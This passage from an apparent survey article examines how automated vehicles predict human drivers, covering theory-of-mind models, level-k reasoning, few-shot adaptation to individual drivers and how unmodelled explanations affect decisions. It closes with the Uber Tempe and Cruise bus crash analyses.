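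The same test casts doubt on the comparison with the Bayesian model. That model doesn't learn habits, so Doering and colleagues expected the change in preferences not to affect it. Yet with 95% of the path seen, its score worsened by 0.84 to about 1.26, worse than it would have scored by spreading the probability evenly. Either the new trips differed in some other way or the Bayesian model was not working properly.

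Doering and colleagues acknowledge that the three layers "lack explicit grounding to actual mental states". The layers are trained to rebuild their input and predict the destination, and nothing ties the layer named "belief" to what a walker believes. Removing layers made the predictions worse, but this could be because a smaller network has less capacity. The simulated walkers always knew the shortest way, so the network had no false beliefs to learn from.

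One proposal is to train the belief layer to predict observable features of the surroundings. This would tie the layer to what is there, which may differ from what the road user thinks is there. If a van hides a cyclist from a driver, a layer trained this way could encode the cyclist and still be wrong about what the driver believes.

### What the other driver expects of the ego vehicle

Some of a driver's most important beliefs are about the ego vehicle. The slowing driver may expect it to merge, or may think its indicator is on by accident. A model of what another person believes about oneself is called second-order theory of mind. Such a model matters most when the other person's belief is wrong, as when the ego vehicle is about to merge and the driver expects it to stay in its lane.

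Parekh, Bramblett and colleagues (2024), in *Using High-Level Patterns to Estimate How Humans Predict a Robot will Behave*, assume that people recognise a broad pattern in a car's behaviour, such as "merging", and expect the car to continue with it, rather than forecasting its exact speed and steering.

The model imitates this by compressing the recent motion of both vehicles into one of a small number of codes. Each code has a few positions that can each take only a few values; three positions with two values each, for example, give 2³ = 8 codes. A second network uses the code and the vehicles' current state to predict the automated car's next movements. During training, it must also reproduce movements from an earlier, randomly chosen moment using the same code, so the code has to describe the whole manoeuvre. On a simulated motorway, three of the codes came to represent merging left, going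 straight and merging right, although nobody had supplied those labels.

To test whether people predict in this way, Parekh and colleagues ran an online study with 22 participants. In each trial, a participant watched four complete encounters and the beginning of a fifth, then predicted the automated vehicle's next three movements from five different positions. Each participant did ten trials on the motorway and ten in a course with obstacles. The error was the difference in direction between the participant's prediction and the model's, from 0 (same direction) to 2 (opposite direction). In both settings, the model with a few codes matched people's predictions better than a similar model with continuous codes (p < 0.01).

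This is direct evidence about people's expectations, which is rare in this literature. However, the participants were watching from outside, not driving. The measure also ignores speed, so it can't distinguish a driver who expects the ego vehicle to brake from one who expects it to accelerate.

A second test used recordings of roundabouts and junctions from the INTERACTION dataset. Parekh and colleagues treated one car in each pair as the robot and the other as the human, gave the models one second of motion, and had them predict the robot's next movement. The model with a few codes again had the lower error (p < 0.001). But the error measured how far each prediction was from what the car did, and nobody had recorded what the other driver expected. The result therefore shows only that the model is better at predicting motion. This is somewhat at odds with the theory, because if people's expectations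 are rougher than real motion, an accurate model of those expectations should not be especially good at predicting real motion.

Parekh and colleagues leave it to future work to use these estimates in choosing a car's actions. Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026), in *What Do You Think I Think?*, used estimates of people's beliefs to choose a computer's actions in a card-sorting task. Thirty people taught the computer a rule for sorting cards. When the computer estimated that a teacher was wrong about what it had learned, it corrected them, for instance by adding that another rule was still possible. Teachers then chose more informative cards than they did with a computer that had no model of their beliefs. An ego vehicle might similarly drift towards the lane marking early, so that the driver behind expects the merge.

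### Where the reasoning stops

If the ego vehicle models what the driver expects it to do, the driver may also be modelling what the ego vehicle expects of them. This reasoning can continue indefinitely, so a model has to limit the number of levels it includes.

Level-k models give each driver a fixed depth of reasoning. Albaba and Yildiz (2020), in *Driver Modeling through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Behavioral Game Theory*, define a level-0 driver as one who doesn't consider what others might do. A level-1 driver chooses the best response to level-0 drivers, a level-2 driver chooses the best response to level-1 drivers, and so on. Albaba and Yildiz stop at level 3 because people in some experiments reasoned no deeper than that.

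Suppose two cars are approaching a point where their lanes join, and a level-0 driver simply keeps going:

| Level | What the driver expects the other to do | What the driver does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Has no expectation | Keeps going |
| 1 | Keep going | Yields |
| 2 | Yield | Keeps going |
| 3 | Keep going | Yields |

The prediction reverses from each level to the next, so two level-1 drivers will both yield and two level-2 drivers will both keep going. If we assumed instead that level-0 drivers yield, the predictions for all higher levels would reverse too. The predictions therefore depend heavily on an assumption about drivers who don't reason about others at all.

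Game theory offers other ways to end the regress of drivers reasoning about each other's reasoning. At a Nash equilibrium, which Schwarting and colleagues used with social value orientation, thinking further would not change either driver's plan. In a leader-follower game, one driver chooses first and the other responds. In *A model of communication-enabled traffic interactions*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023) object that game theory usually assumes drivers who maximise their reward, cannot communicate and choose from a short list of actions. Their modelled drivers keep to a plan until their belief about where the other car will be makes the plan seem too risky. This avoids the regress because the belief is about the other car's position, not the other driver's thoughts. They showed plausible merging in simulation, but left a comparison with human drivers for later.

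### Does deeper reasoning predict real drivers better?

*Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games* (Tian, Tomizuka and Sun, 2021) reports the most favourable result. Its model combines level-k reasoning with the exponential rule, so that drivers usually, but not always, choose the best response. After each action, the model uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each level.

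They learned drivers' rewards from 30 recorded merges in the INTERACTION dataset and tried to reproduce 15 others. The model that inferred drivers' reasoning levels was right about who yielded in 93% of cases, compared with 73% for a version in which everyone reasons one step deep and 60% for a leader-follower model. In one merge, the one-step version produced a deadlock in which both drivers yielded at first, as in the table above.

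These percentages correspond to 14, 11 and 9 correct answers out of only 15 test merges. Tian and colleagues don't explain how they chose the levels for those merges. If they inferred the levels from the same merges, the model was given part of the answer in advance. The result supports letting drivers differ in how deeply they reason more than it supports deep reasoning itself.

Albaba and Yildiz report that their level-k drivers matched real ones in up to 77% of situations on US-101 and 72% on I-80. They counted a situation as a match when the modelled choices were statistically indistinguishable from the real ones, sometimes based on only three observations. Choosing at random matched about 34% of situations on US-101 under the same conditions. They tested no other alternative, so we can't tell from their figures whether deeper reasoning helps.

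Two studies of a busy junction in Waterloo, Canada, support different conclusions. *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality* (2020) analysed 12,526 encounters involving turning vehicles. Models in which drivers aim for an equilibrium but make errors generally fitted the data and predicted new encounters better than models with level-0 drivers or a mixture of levels 0 and 1. The exception was an equilibrium model with only one trajectory for each manoeuvre, which made the worst predictions of all the models.

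In *Generalized dynamic cognitive hierarchy models for strategic driving behavior*, Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki (2021) gave level-0 drivers a more realistic rule: wait as long as waiting is safe enough, and otherwise go. Across 1,678 encounters in Canada and Germany, this rule matched 82–92% of decisions, depending on the place and the turn direction. A model of level-1 drivers who respond to such rules matched 51–65%, and a standard level-k model matched 18–44%.

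This comparison gives the simple rule two advantages. A turning driver normally has to give way, so a rule that prefers waiting will usually be right. Any safe way of waiting also counts as a match for the rule, whereas the standard level-k model had to give the observed choice a probability of at least 0.5. Still, the level-0 drivers in the earlier study planned for either the best or the worst outcome, and deeper reasoning may have done better there partly because it was compared with such crude drivers. Overall, there is little good evidence that models with deeper reasoning predict drivers better.

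A driver's level may not be a lasting trait either. Tian and colleagues noticed that drivers sometimes seemed to compete for the higher level at the start of a merge. In *Act to Reason* (2021), simulated drivers who could change level from moment to moment had significantly fewer collisions than those with fixed levels. In *GameFormer* (2023), a level is a step in a calculation rather than a driver's trait. Each stage of the neural network predicts how road users will respond to the previous stage's predictions.

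### Whether the name "belief" adds anything

Researchers who favour theory of mind assume that a variable representing a belief explains more than an unnamed variable that predicts equally well. Cuzzolin argues that theory of mind, unlike trajectory prediction, can explain why people act as they do, and that it could help in rare situations with few recordings to learn from. But he notes that if a machine learns its theory of mind from observations, it is unclear how that theory would make up for a lack of them.

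The opposing view, as with intentions, is that a network can learn whatever distinctions it needs without anyone naming them. In *LSTM model predicting outcome of strategic thinking task exhibits representations of level-k* (2023), a network learned to predict the outcome of a game against a computer opponent, and a separate classifier could identify the opponent's level of reasoning from the network's internal activity. When the researcher joined two recordings so that the opponent changed level halfway through, the classifier's output changed too. HiVAE, by contrast, has a variable named "belief" that may not represent a belief.

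What matters, then, is whether a variable behaves like a belief. A driver's belief should depend on what the driver could see, and a fact hidden from the driver should make no difference to it. The hidden cyclist allows a test of this. A careful driver should act as follows:

| | Driver has a clear view | Van blocks the view |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist in the lane | Waits | Turns |
| Lane empty | Turns | Turns |

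Suppose researchers train two predictors only on scenes where drivers have a clear view of the lane. One calculates what the driver can see and uses it to estimate what the driver believes, while the other is an ordinary network that receives the same positions. In these scenes, "drivers wait when there is a cyclist" and "drivers wait when they believe there is a cyclist" fit equally well, so the two predictors could have the same score. The researchers should then test both on scenes where a van hides the cyclist from the driver. If only the predictor with the belief variable forecasts that the driver will turn, the variable accounts for behavior that the other predictor missed. If both do, calling a variable a belief adds no predictive power, although an engineer may still find a named variable easier to check.

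Researchers could also change the variable directly. Switching it from "lane is empty" to "cyclist is coming", with everything else in the scene held fixed, should change the forecast from turning to waiting. The Waterloo recordings come from a drone, so researchers could calculate what each driver could see. But hidden cyclists are probably rare in such recordings, and a driving simulator would let researchers place the van and the cyclist as they choose without putting anyone at risk.

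## Learning a new driver from a few examples

Even a predictor trained on many drivers will have to predict the behavior of new ones, and some of them will drive unlike the average. Few-shot adaptation takes a model trained on many people and fits it to a new person using a few examples.

The new driver may be the car's own user or a stranger. A car can record its user for weeks, measure how they press the pedals and ask them what they like. It sees the driver in the next lane only from outside, often for less than a minute, and may never encounter them again. A car adapts to its user mainly to drive the way they like, but to a stranger only to predict what they will do next.

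### Learning where to start

Model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML, is a general method by Finn and colleagues for training a model that adapts quickly. In traffic, each driver is a separate learning task, and training alternates between two updates. The inner update copies the shared parameters θ and adjusts the copy to a few examples from one driver:

θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ; the driver's first examples)

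The outer update tests each adjusted copy on other examples from the same driver, then changes the shared parameters so that the copies would have done better:

θ ← θ − β∇ΣL(θ′; the driver's other examples)

Here L is the prediction error, ∇ is its slope with respect to the parameters, α and β are step sizes, and Σ adds up the errors over several drivers. MAML optimizes the parameters to predict each driver well after a small adjustment, whereas ordinary training optimizes them to predict all drivers fairly well without one.

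Suppose a model has one parameter, the time gap a driver likes to keep from the car in front. Driver A likes 1 second and driver B likes 2 seconds. A's recordings reveal this clearly, with an error of 0.9(θ − 1)², while B's reveal it only faintly, with an error of 0.1(θ − 2)². Ordinary training minimises the sum of the errors and settles on 1.1 seconds. With α = 0.5, one inner update covers 90% of the distance to A's preference but only 10% of the distance to B's, so MAML does best by starting near B:

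| Starting point | After one update for A, who likes 1 s | After one update for B, who likes 2 s |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, 1.1 s | 1.01 s | 1.19 s |
| MAML, 1.9 s | 1.09 s | 1.91 s |

Before any adjustment, the MAML starting point is worse for A and has a higher total error. It is useful only if the car will have examples from the new driver.

### A formula with a network inside

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *MetaFollower*, apply MAML to car following, in which one car drives behind another in the same lane. They combine a neural network with the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for the following driver's acceleration:

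a = a₀ × [1 − (v / v₀)^λ − (S / s)²]

S = S₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(a₀b))

The car's speed is v, its gap to the car in front is s, and Δv is how much faster it is going than that car. The other symbols describe the driver: desired speed v₀, desired time gap T, minimum gap S₀, maximum acceleration a₀, comfortable braking b, and a constant λ. The driver accelerates towards the desired speed and brakes when the gap s is too small compared with the desired gap S.

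Suppose a driver is going at 10 m/s, 25 metres behind a car at the same speed, and a₀ and b are both 1 m/s², v₀ is 20 m/s, λ is 4 and S₀ is 2 metres. If T is 1.5 seconds, the desired gap is 17 metres and the driver accelerates at 0.48 m/s². If T is 2.5 seconds, the desired gap is 27 metres and the driver brakes at 0.23 m/s².

A few examples may not be enough to find these values. At 10 m/s, a driver with S₀ = 7 metres and T = 1 second also has a desired gap of 17 metres, and so behaves exactly like the first driver. At 20 m/s, this driver's desired gap is 27 metres, while the first driver's is 32 metres. Recordings made at a single speed can't distinguish the two drivers, and a small set of recordings is more likely to cover only one speed.

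MetaFollower uses MAML to train a recurrent network that sets new parameters for the formula at each moment, based on the recent speed, gap and relative speed. This makes the formula more flexible, but the changing parameters are hard to interpret as lasting preferences, as is a social value orientation that shifts during a merge.

The data are 3,050 stretches of car following by 44 drivers in Shanghai, each longer than 15 seconds. Chen and colleagues used 33 drivers for training and 11 for testing. They adapted the model to each test driver with a third of that driver's recordings and simulated the rest:

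| Model | Squared error in the gap (m²) | Simulated collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model | 29.26 | 0 |
| Network trained only on the new drivers | 26.67 | 34 |
| Network trained on the 33 drivers, then adapted | 16.86 | 15 |
| The same network with MAML | 14.66 | 11 |
| Network that sets the formula's parameters, without MAML | 14.06 | 4 |
| MetaFollower (the same, with MAML) | 10.95 | 0 |

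Adding MAML to the combined model reduces the squared error by 22%, which lowers the typical error from 3.7 metres to 3.3. The formula contributes about as much as MAML does. The lack of collisions is not an improvement over the plain formula, which also caused none. The formula's braking term grows steeply as the gap closes, a safeguard that an unrestricted network lacks.

The comparison with the plain formula is hard to interpret because Chen and colleagues do not say whether they fitted the formula to the training drivers or to the new ones. If they fitted it to the training drivers, some of MetaFollower's advantage comes simply from having seen data from the new drivers.

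### How few is few?

The published collision rates imply 609 test recordings, so each of the eleven test drivers must have supplied about 28 recordings for adaptation, or at least seven minutes of car following. That is more than the average across all 44 drivers, where a third of the recordings comes to about 23 each. A car could easily collect that much from its user, but to collect it from a stranger, it would have to stay near the same driver for much of a journey.

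Chen and colleagues also don't report the error before adaptation, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from learning about the individual. They could check this by adapting the model to one driver and testing it on another. If the error hardly rose, the model would have learned how people in Shanghai follow cars in general and little about that driver.

Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues (2022), in *A Study on Learning and Simulating Personalized Car-Following Driving Style*, varied the number of examples. They learned reward functions for 42 drivers in Michigan and sorted the drivers into four groups. They assigned each of seven new drivers to the group whose driving looked most similar, using up to ten recordings of at least 30 seconds. To check each assignment, they learned a reward function from that driver's remaining recordings, which numbered more than 50.

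With fewer than six recordings, the assignment was right for at most four of the seven drivers. With six, eight or nine recordings, it was right for six drivers, the best result. Accuracy was lower with seven or ten recordings, which shows how much one driver can affect the result in such a small test. The groups may also partly reflect traffic conditions. Drivers in one group preferred low speeds and short gaps, which Sheng and colleagues describe as the usual strategy in heavy traffic.

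Tuning a model to a few examples of one person's driving can make it less safe elsewhere. In *PP-TIL*, Lin, He and Yu (2024) trained a planner on Waymo recordings and then tuned it to a "user" with 64 short samples. Tuning on those samples alone reduced the planning error on the user's driving from 0.60 to 0.46 metres at three seconds, but raised the collision rate elsewhere from 3.1% to 3.8%. When half of each training batch came from the general recordings and the training also rewarded matching the user's style, the collision rate was 2.9% and the error on the user's driving was 0.51 metres.

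The improvement shows that keeping general data helps. However, Lin and colleagues made each artificial user by grouping similar samples and taking the 64 nearest the centre of the group. A real person's recordings would include some atypical days, which this procedure removes.

### Asking the driver instead

*Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a questionnaire to adapt a car to its user. One network turns the user's answers into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the person. A second network turns a stretch of that person's driving into a list of the same length. Training makes the two lists similar when they come from the same person and different when they don't. The driving model then uses the questionnaire's list to adjust its speed and steering, so a new user doesn't have to supply any driving data.

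Thirty people each drove twenty scenarios in a simulator. Wang and colleagues tuned the car to 25 of them and held back the other five as new drivers, then reported detailed results for two familiar drivers and two new ones. They grouped the drivers by their recorded driving and checked whether the car's driving fell into the right group. It did so on 11 of 12 routes for each familiar driver and 10 of 12 for each new one. With an earlier method, which gives the car a weight for speed and a weight for comfort, it did so on three routes for one new driver and four for the other. Ten evaluators also rated how closely the car's driving resembled the person's. For the two new drivers, the ratings averaged 7.8 and 8.0 out of 10, compared with 3.9 and 3.5 for the earlier method.

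These results show that the car can imitate a kind of driver, which is easier than imitating an individual. One familiar driver and one new driver were both fast, and the car averaged 8.5 m/s when imitating one and 8.8 m/s when imitating the other. A harder test would show evaluators a drive and ask which of these two people it was meant to imitate. The questionnaire covers demographics, driving history and typical reasons for driving. With only 25 people to learn from, the model may give a new user the habits of whoever gave similar answers.

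In *StyleDrive*, Hao, Jing and colleagues (2025) offer a much larger benchmark, with nearly 30,000 clips from Singapore and the United States labelled aggressive, normal or conservative. A set of rules and a vision-language model are each used to classify every clip. A clip is labelled aggressive if either method classifies it that way, but conservative only if both do. Human reviewers check difficult cases.

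The benchmark's score combines safety with progress and comfort, and the standards for progress and comfort depend on the labelled style. Three of the four driving models that Hao and colleagues tested did better when they received the label. The best was a version of DiffusionDrive, which they also tested with the same label for every clip:

| Style given to the model | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
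| None (original model) | 79.3 |
| The clip's own label | 84.1 |
| Always conservative | 83.9 |
| Always normal | 83.5 |
| Always aggressive | 83.0 |

The model keeps most of its advantage when every clip gets the same label, whichever of the three it is. A constant label contains no information about the clip, so the gain probably comes more from the extra layers that process the label, or from having labels during training, than from having the right style label.

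The labels also apply to clips rather than drivers, so the same driver can be labeled aggressive in one clip and conservative in the next. StyleDrive can test whether a car drives in a requested style, but not whether the car can learn a person's style from a few examples. Hao and colleagues call inferring style from a user's long-term profile an open challenge.

### Adapting during the encounter

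When the ego vehicle predicts where an unfamiliar driver's car will be in two seconds, it can check the prediction two seconds later. Test-time training uses such checks to update the predictor while it is running. *T4P* (2024) keeps a separate token, a short list of numbers, for each road user it is tracking. It updates the token by having the network reconstruct and predict that road user's motion, and continues until the road user leaves the scene.

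Learning a new driver this way still takes time. If the ego vehicle has watched the slowing driver for only three seconds, it cannot yet have checked a four-second forecast against what the driver did. MetaTraj, a method covered in the 2025 survey by Wang and colleagues, avoids this wait by making practice tasks from the observed track alone. For example, a task might hide the last second of the track and have the network predict it from the first two. However, if the driver has held a steady speed, these tasks are easy and give no information about how the driver would respond to a merge.

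### Reducing what there is to learn

A model can also learn from fewer examples by assuming that people have a lot in common and learning only the differences. In *Cross-cultural Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Data-light Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2025) divide a driving model into an "archetype" that all drivers share and a set of weights for each country's driving culture. They trained the whole model on German motorway recordings, kept the archetype, and refitted the weights with 1.33% of a Chinese dataset or 2.2% of an American one.

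They then compared the model's times to collision (how long two cars would take to collide if they kept their speeds) with those of real drivers. For China, the error was 1.8 seconds with refitting and 5.5 seconds without. A network trained only on Chinese data had an error of 2.4 seconds with 80% of the data and 8.0 seconds with 30%. That network is of a different type, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the German data. Some of the figures also look wrong. In two example drives, one Chinese and one American, the average errors in forward acceleration are the same to four decimal places for both methods.

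The differences the model learns as cultural may partly reflect congestion, a problem that also affected StylePredict's comparison of cities. Cars in the German recordings mostly travelled at 15 to 45 m/s, while those in the other two countries stayed below 25 m/s. The method adapts to a country's drivers as a group, using examples from many of them. An engineer could refit the weights for one person in the same way, but Lu and colleagues did not test how many examples that would take.

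*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that much of what people do follows a simple routine. Its system, ROTE, uses a language model to write short programs that could have produced a person's observed actions, then weighs the programs using Bayes' rule.

Each program predicts one action at every step. ROTE gives that action a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε among the others, which allows for occasional departures from the routine.

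Suppose a driver in a queue lets one car in and refuses the next, then does the same at a second queue. One possible program is "let everyone in", and another is "let one car in, then close the gap". With ε = 0.1, the first program gives these four actions a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 ≈ 0.008, and the second gives them 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66. Even if the first program was four times as likely before these observations, the second now has a probability of 0.95. A model that learned only how often this driver yields would give the next car a 50% chance of being let in, while the second program predicts which cars the driver will let in.

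Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in a small grid world and a household simulator, but it has not been tried on traffic. In the grid world, after observing 20 steps, it predicted a person's next actions about as well as other people could. People were still much better at predicting some goal-directed behaviour, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. When ROTE applied its programs to the same simulated agent in a new layout, its accuracy fell but remained higher than that of the other methods. Routines would suit a stranger who is waiting at a junction or merging in turn, but would be less suited to a driver who has abandoned any routine to brake for a hidden child.

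### Does a driver have a stable style?

Adapting to a driver is worthwhile only if their past driving helps predict their future driving. The cleanest evidence that it does comes from *A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). Eleven people followed an automated car that repeated the same sequence of speeds, up to 12 times per person. Differences between drivers accounted for 75.3% of the residual variance, and differences between runs by the same driver accounted for 24.7%. People evidently have recognisable driving habits when the traffic is the same.

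*Offline reconstruction of missing vehicle trajectory data from 3D LIDAR* (2017), however, cites research that attributes more of the error in fitted car-following models to variation in each driver's own behaviour than to differences between drivers. *A Driving Regime-Embedded Deep Learning Framework for Modeling Intra-Driver Heterogeneity* (2025) cites a similar finding about fluctuations in following behaviour.

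Some of the disagreement comes from the method of measurement. *Calibrating the Local and Platoon Dynamics of Car-following Models* (2016) fits a model to one vehicle and counts the remaining error as variation within the driver, so any movement the model can't reproduce looks like inconsistency. With the Intelligent Driver Model, the variance between drivers was 5.9 times the variance within them under one fitting method and 0.6 times under another, on the same recordings.

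Zhou and colleagues' figure has the opposite weakness. Their drivers repeatedly followed the same car through the same speeds, so the experiment left out most of what makes one journey different from another. The share of variation within drivers is probably higher on ordinary roads.

Some drivers are more consistent than others. *Characterizing driver heterogeneity within stochastic traffic simulation* (2021) measured how widely each driver's style varied in the same vehicle, and found that most mild drivers varied little. A few examples may therefore be enough for a mild driver but not for someone whose driving varies a lot.

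If people have stable driving styles, a computer should be able to identify drivers by how they drive. *Driver Identification through Stochastic Multi-State Car-Following Modeling* (2020) proposes that variation in car following can indicate a driver's identity or state. Identity and state are very different, and a method that recognises a driver from another part of the same trip may be detecting that the person is tired or that the road is wet. Evidence of a lasting style would have to come from drives on different days, ideally in different cars.

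How a person drives depends on their surroundings. Chen and colleagues cite a study of Waymo recordings in which people kept shorter time gaps and drove more smoothly behind an automated car than behind a human driver. A style learned from ordinary traffic may therefore not describe how someone behaves around the ego vehicle. They also cite a study in which drivers differed more from one another as fog cleared, which suggests that difficult conditions can hide people's habits.

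Mood, time pressure and passengers could change a person's driving just as much, but Zhou and colleagues' experiment was not designed to measure their effects. Drive My Way separates lasting habits from temporary wishes, and lets the user say things like "I'm late for work". But a language model and expert reviewers decided how the car should respond, so the car's behaviour is not evidence of how people drive when they are late. Researchers could test the effects of time pressure and passengers directly by repeating the same programme of speeds with each driver, both rushed and unhurried, and both alone and with a passenger.

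### Treating variation as part of the driver

A model of a person should include how much their driving varies, but a common way of fitting models removes this. Suppose a driver's gap varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 3 metres, and a model has the right average. Zhou and colleagues show that the expected squared error of a simulated run is

(difference between the averages)² + (model's variance) + (driver's variance).

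A model that varies as much as the driver does has an error of 0 + 9 + 9 = 18, so it scores worse than a less realistic model that doesn't vary at all, which has an error of 9.

They recommend the energy score, which is the average distance between the simulated runs and the real one, minus half the average distance between pairs of simulated runs. The second part rewards realistic variation. In a simulation where the true amount of randomness was 0.47, minimising the average squared error gave an estimate of zero, while minimising the energy score gave typical estimates of 0.38 from one run and 0.45 from twelve.

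If a model doesn't allow a driver's behaviour to vary between trips, it can account for an unusual trip only by changing its description of the driver. For example, if someone follows closely on the way to hospital, the model will infer that they generally prefer short gaps.

### When a few bad trips look like character

Suppose 2% of drivers are habitual tailgaters, who follow too closely on 90% of their trips. Everyone else does so on 10% of trips, when they are late or upset. After one trip with close following, the probability that the driver is a habitual tailgater is

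(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 0.16.

After two such trips it is 0.62, and after three it is 0.94. But trips, like successive video frames, may not be independent evidence. If a relative is in hospital all week, the driver may be hurrying on all three trips for that reason, and 0.94 would then be far too high.

Counting three clips from one journey as three trips would be worse still, giving 0.94 when the evidence supports 0.16. Zhou and colleagues measured a similar effect in simulation, using ranges that should have contained the true parameter 95% of the time. Ranges calculated from overlapping pieces of one run contained it 80% of the time, compared with 96% for ranges calculated from 12 separate runs. Ten short drives on different days are probably more useful for learning about a person than one long drive.

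A strong prior based on the whole population protects against such errors. If drivers' habits and their day-to-day variation both follow bell curves, the best estimate lies between the population's average and the new driver's average. The weight on the new driver's average is

w = nr / (nr + 1),

where n is the number of separate trips and r is the variance between drivers divided by the variance within them. MAML has a similar effect when it makes only a few small updates, because the adapted model stays close to its starting point.

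Suppose the average driver keeps a gap of 1.5 seconds, and a new driver has averaged 0.7 seconds so far. The table uses the highest and lowest ratios above, and the ratio of 3.0 implied by Zhou and colleagues' experiment. None of these was a measurement of time gaps, so the results are only illustrations:

| Ratio r | Estimate after one trip | After three trips | After ten trips |
|---|---|---|---|
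| 0.6 | 1.20 s | 0.99 s | 0.81 s |
| 3.0 | 0.90 s | 0.78 s | 0.73 s |
| 5.9 | 0.82 s | 0.74 s | 0.71 s |

If the first trip was a rush to hospital by someone who normally keeps a gap of 1.5 seconds, the top row is the safest, with an error of 0.3 seconds. If the driver always keeps 0.7 seconds, the top row is the worst, and its estimate is still 0.29 seconds too high after three trips. A model that changes its estimate slowly is less likely to misjudge an ordinary driver after one odd trip, but it takes longer to fit an unusual driver. Adaptation may matter most for unusual drivers, since a model of the average driver already predicts ordinary ones fairly well.

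A prior with a separate group for unusual drivers, such as the 2% who tailgate, lets the estimate move faster once the evidence is strong. But this works only for kinds of driver that someone has thought to include or that appear in the training data. MetaFollower was trained on data from 33 drivers, who may not include anyone with a habit that one driver in a hundred has.

It often doesn't matter whether a stranger leaves a short gap out of habit or because of a bad day, since either will probably last for the next few seconds. T4P updates its description of a driver during an encounter and then stops, which suits this case well. The distinction matters much more for the car's own user. If the car mistakes a week of hurried trips for a preference, it may keep following too closely long after the user has stopped being in a hurry.

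## When a person does something the model left out

After a car forecasts what other road users might do, it has to choose an action. One standard way is to score how bad each possible outcome would be, multiply each score by the outcome's probability, add up the results for each action, and choose the action with the lowest total, or expected cost.

Suppose stopping carries a penalty of 1 point, for the delay and discomfort, and a collision carries a penalty of 1,000. If the chance of a collision is p, driving on has an expected penalty of 1,000p, so the car should stop once p passes 0.001, or 0.1%. If a pedestrian has a 1% chance of stepping out and being hit, the expected penalty for driving on is 10 points, so the car should stop even though the pedestrian will most likely stay on the kerb.

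The same calculation applies to the slowing car in the next lane. Weighting all three explanations gave a 17.5% chance that the gap would close, while assuming that the driver was yielding gave 5%. If one closed gap in a hundred leads to a collision, merging has an expected penalty of 1.75 points by the first estimate and 0.5 by the second. Waiting has a penalty of 1 point, so the ego vehicle waits if it weights all three explanations but merges if it uses only the most likely one.

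### Explanations that start at zero

An unlikely explanation can change a decision only if the model includes it. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so an explanation with a prior of zero keeps a probability of zero whatever the evidence.

Suppose a car's software is tracking a person crossing the road but considers only two explanations, a vehicle driving along its lane (70%) and a stationary object (30%). A sideways movement has a probability of 0.01 if the object is a vehicle, 0.02 if it is stationary (because of measurement error) and 0.9 if it is a person crossing. The table compares this software with two alternatives. One includes "person crossing" with a prior of 0.1%. The other leaves it out but assigns a prior of 1% to "none of these", under which any movement has a probability of 0.05.

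| Separate sideways movements observed | Crossing, with a prior of zero | Crossing, with a prior of 0.1% | "None of these", with a prior of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1 | 0% | 6% | 4% |
| 2 | 0% | 81% | 12% |
| 3 | 0% | 99.6% | 29% |
| 4 | 0% | over 99.9% | 53% |

After four movements, the original software assigns an 87% probability to the walking person being a stationary object, because its only other explanation fits the movements even worse.

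The "none of these" hypothesis gains probability slowly because it has to allow for every kind of movement. It also doesn't indicate where the person is going, but the car can still slow down and leave more room. Wang and colleagues recommend a similar safeguard for whole predictors, which should detect unfamiliar conditions, assess how serious they are and trigger a fallback. DriveMind can generate new hypotheses as it runs, but that helps only if its language model produces the right one.

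### A pedestrian outside a crossing

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software had made of her:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None in the car's way |
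| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its typical goal and its earlier positions. If the software classified something in a traffic lane as a vehicle or a bicycle, it assigned the goal of continuing along that lane. It assigned no goal to unknown objects and treated them as stationary. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that the woman was moving sideways.

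The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crossing. It could still predict their path across the road from their observed motion, but only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians, and it never classified this woman as one. The NTSB attributes this to a design that "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

The system wrongly assumed that anything in a traffic lane travels along it. Adding the far side of the road to her possible goals would have helped, but so would the simpler step of keeping a record of where she had been. Even a constant-velocity forecast would probably have put her in the car's path. Within the limits Uber had set on automatic braking, the car needed about 42 metres to stop. It was still about 48 metres away 2.5 seconds before impact, so a correct forecast at that moment would have left just enough room.

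Inferring her preferences would have added little. Estimating her beliefs might have helped, because video shows her looking towards the car about a second before impact, and she may not have noticed it earlier. But the software would first have had to recognise a person.

Poor prediction was only one of the causes. The car's human operator was looking down for most of the last six seconds before the crash, and her phone was streaming a television show. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes.

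### A hidden bus and a pickup facing backwards

In March 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the car first detected both sections of the bus as the bus pulled out from a stop. The rear section then hid the front one, and the bus began to slow. The software predicted the rear section's motion as if the front were still moving forward and pulling it along, so the car braked too late. Cruise updated all 300 of its systems two days later.

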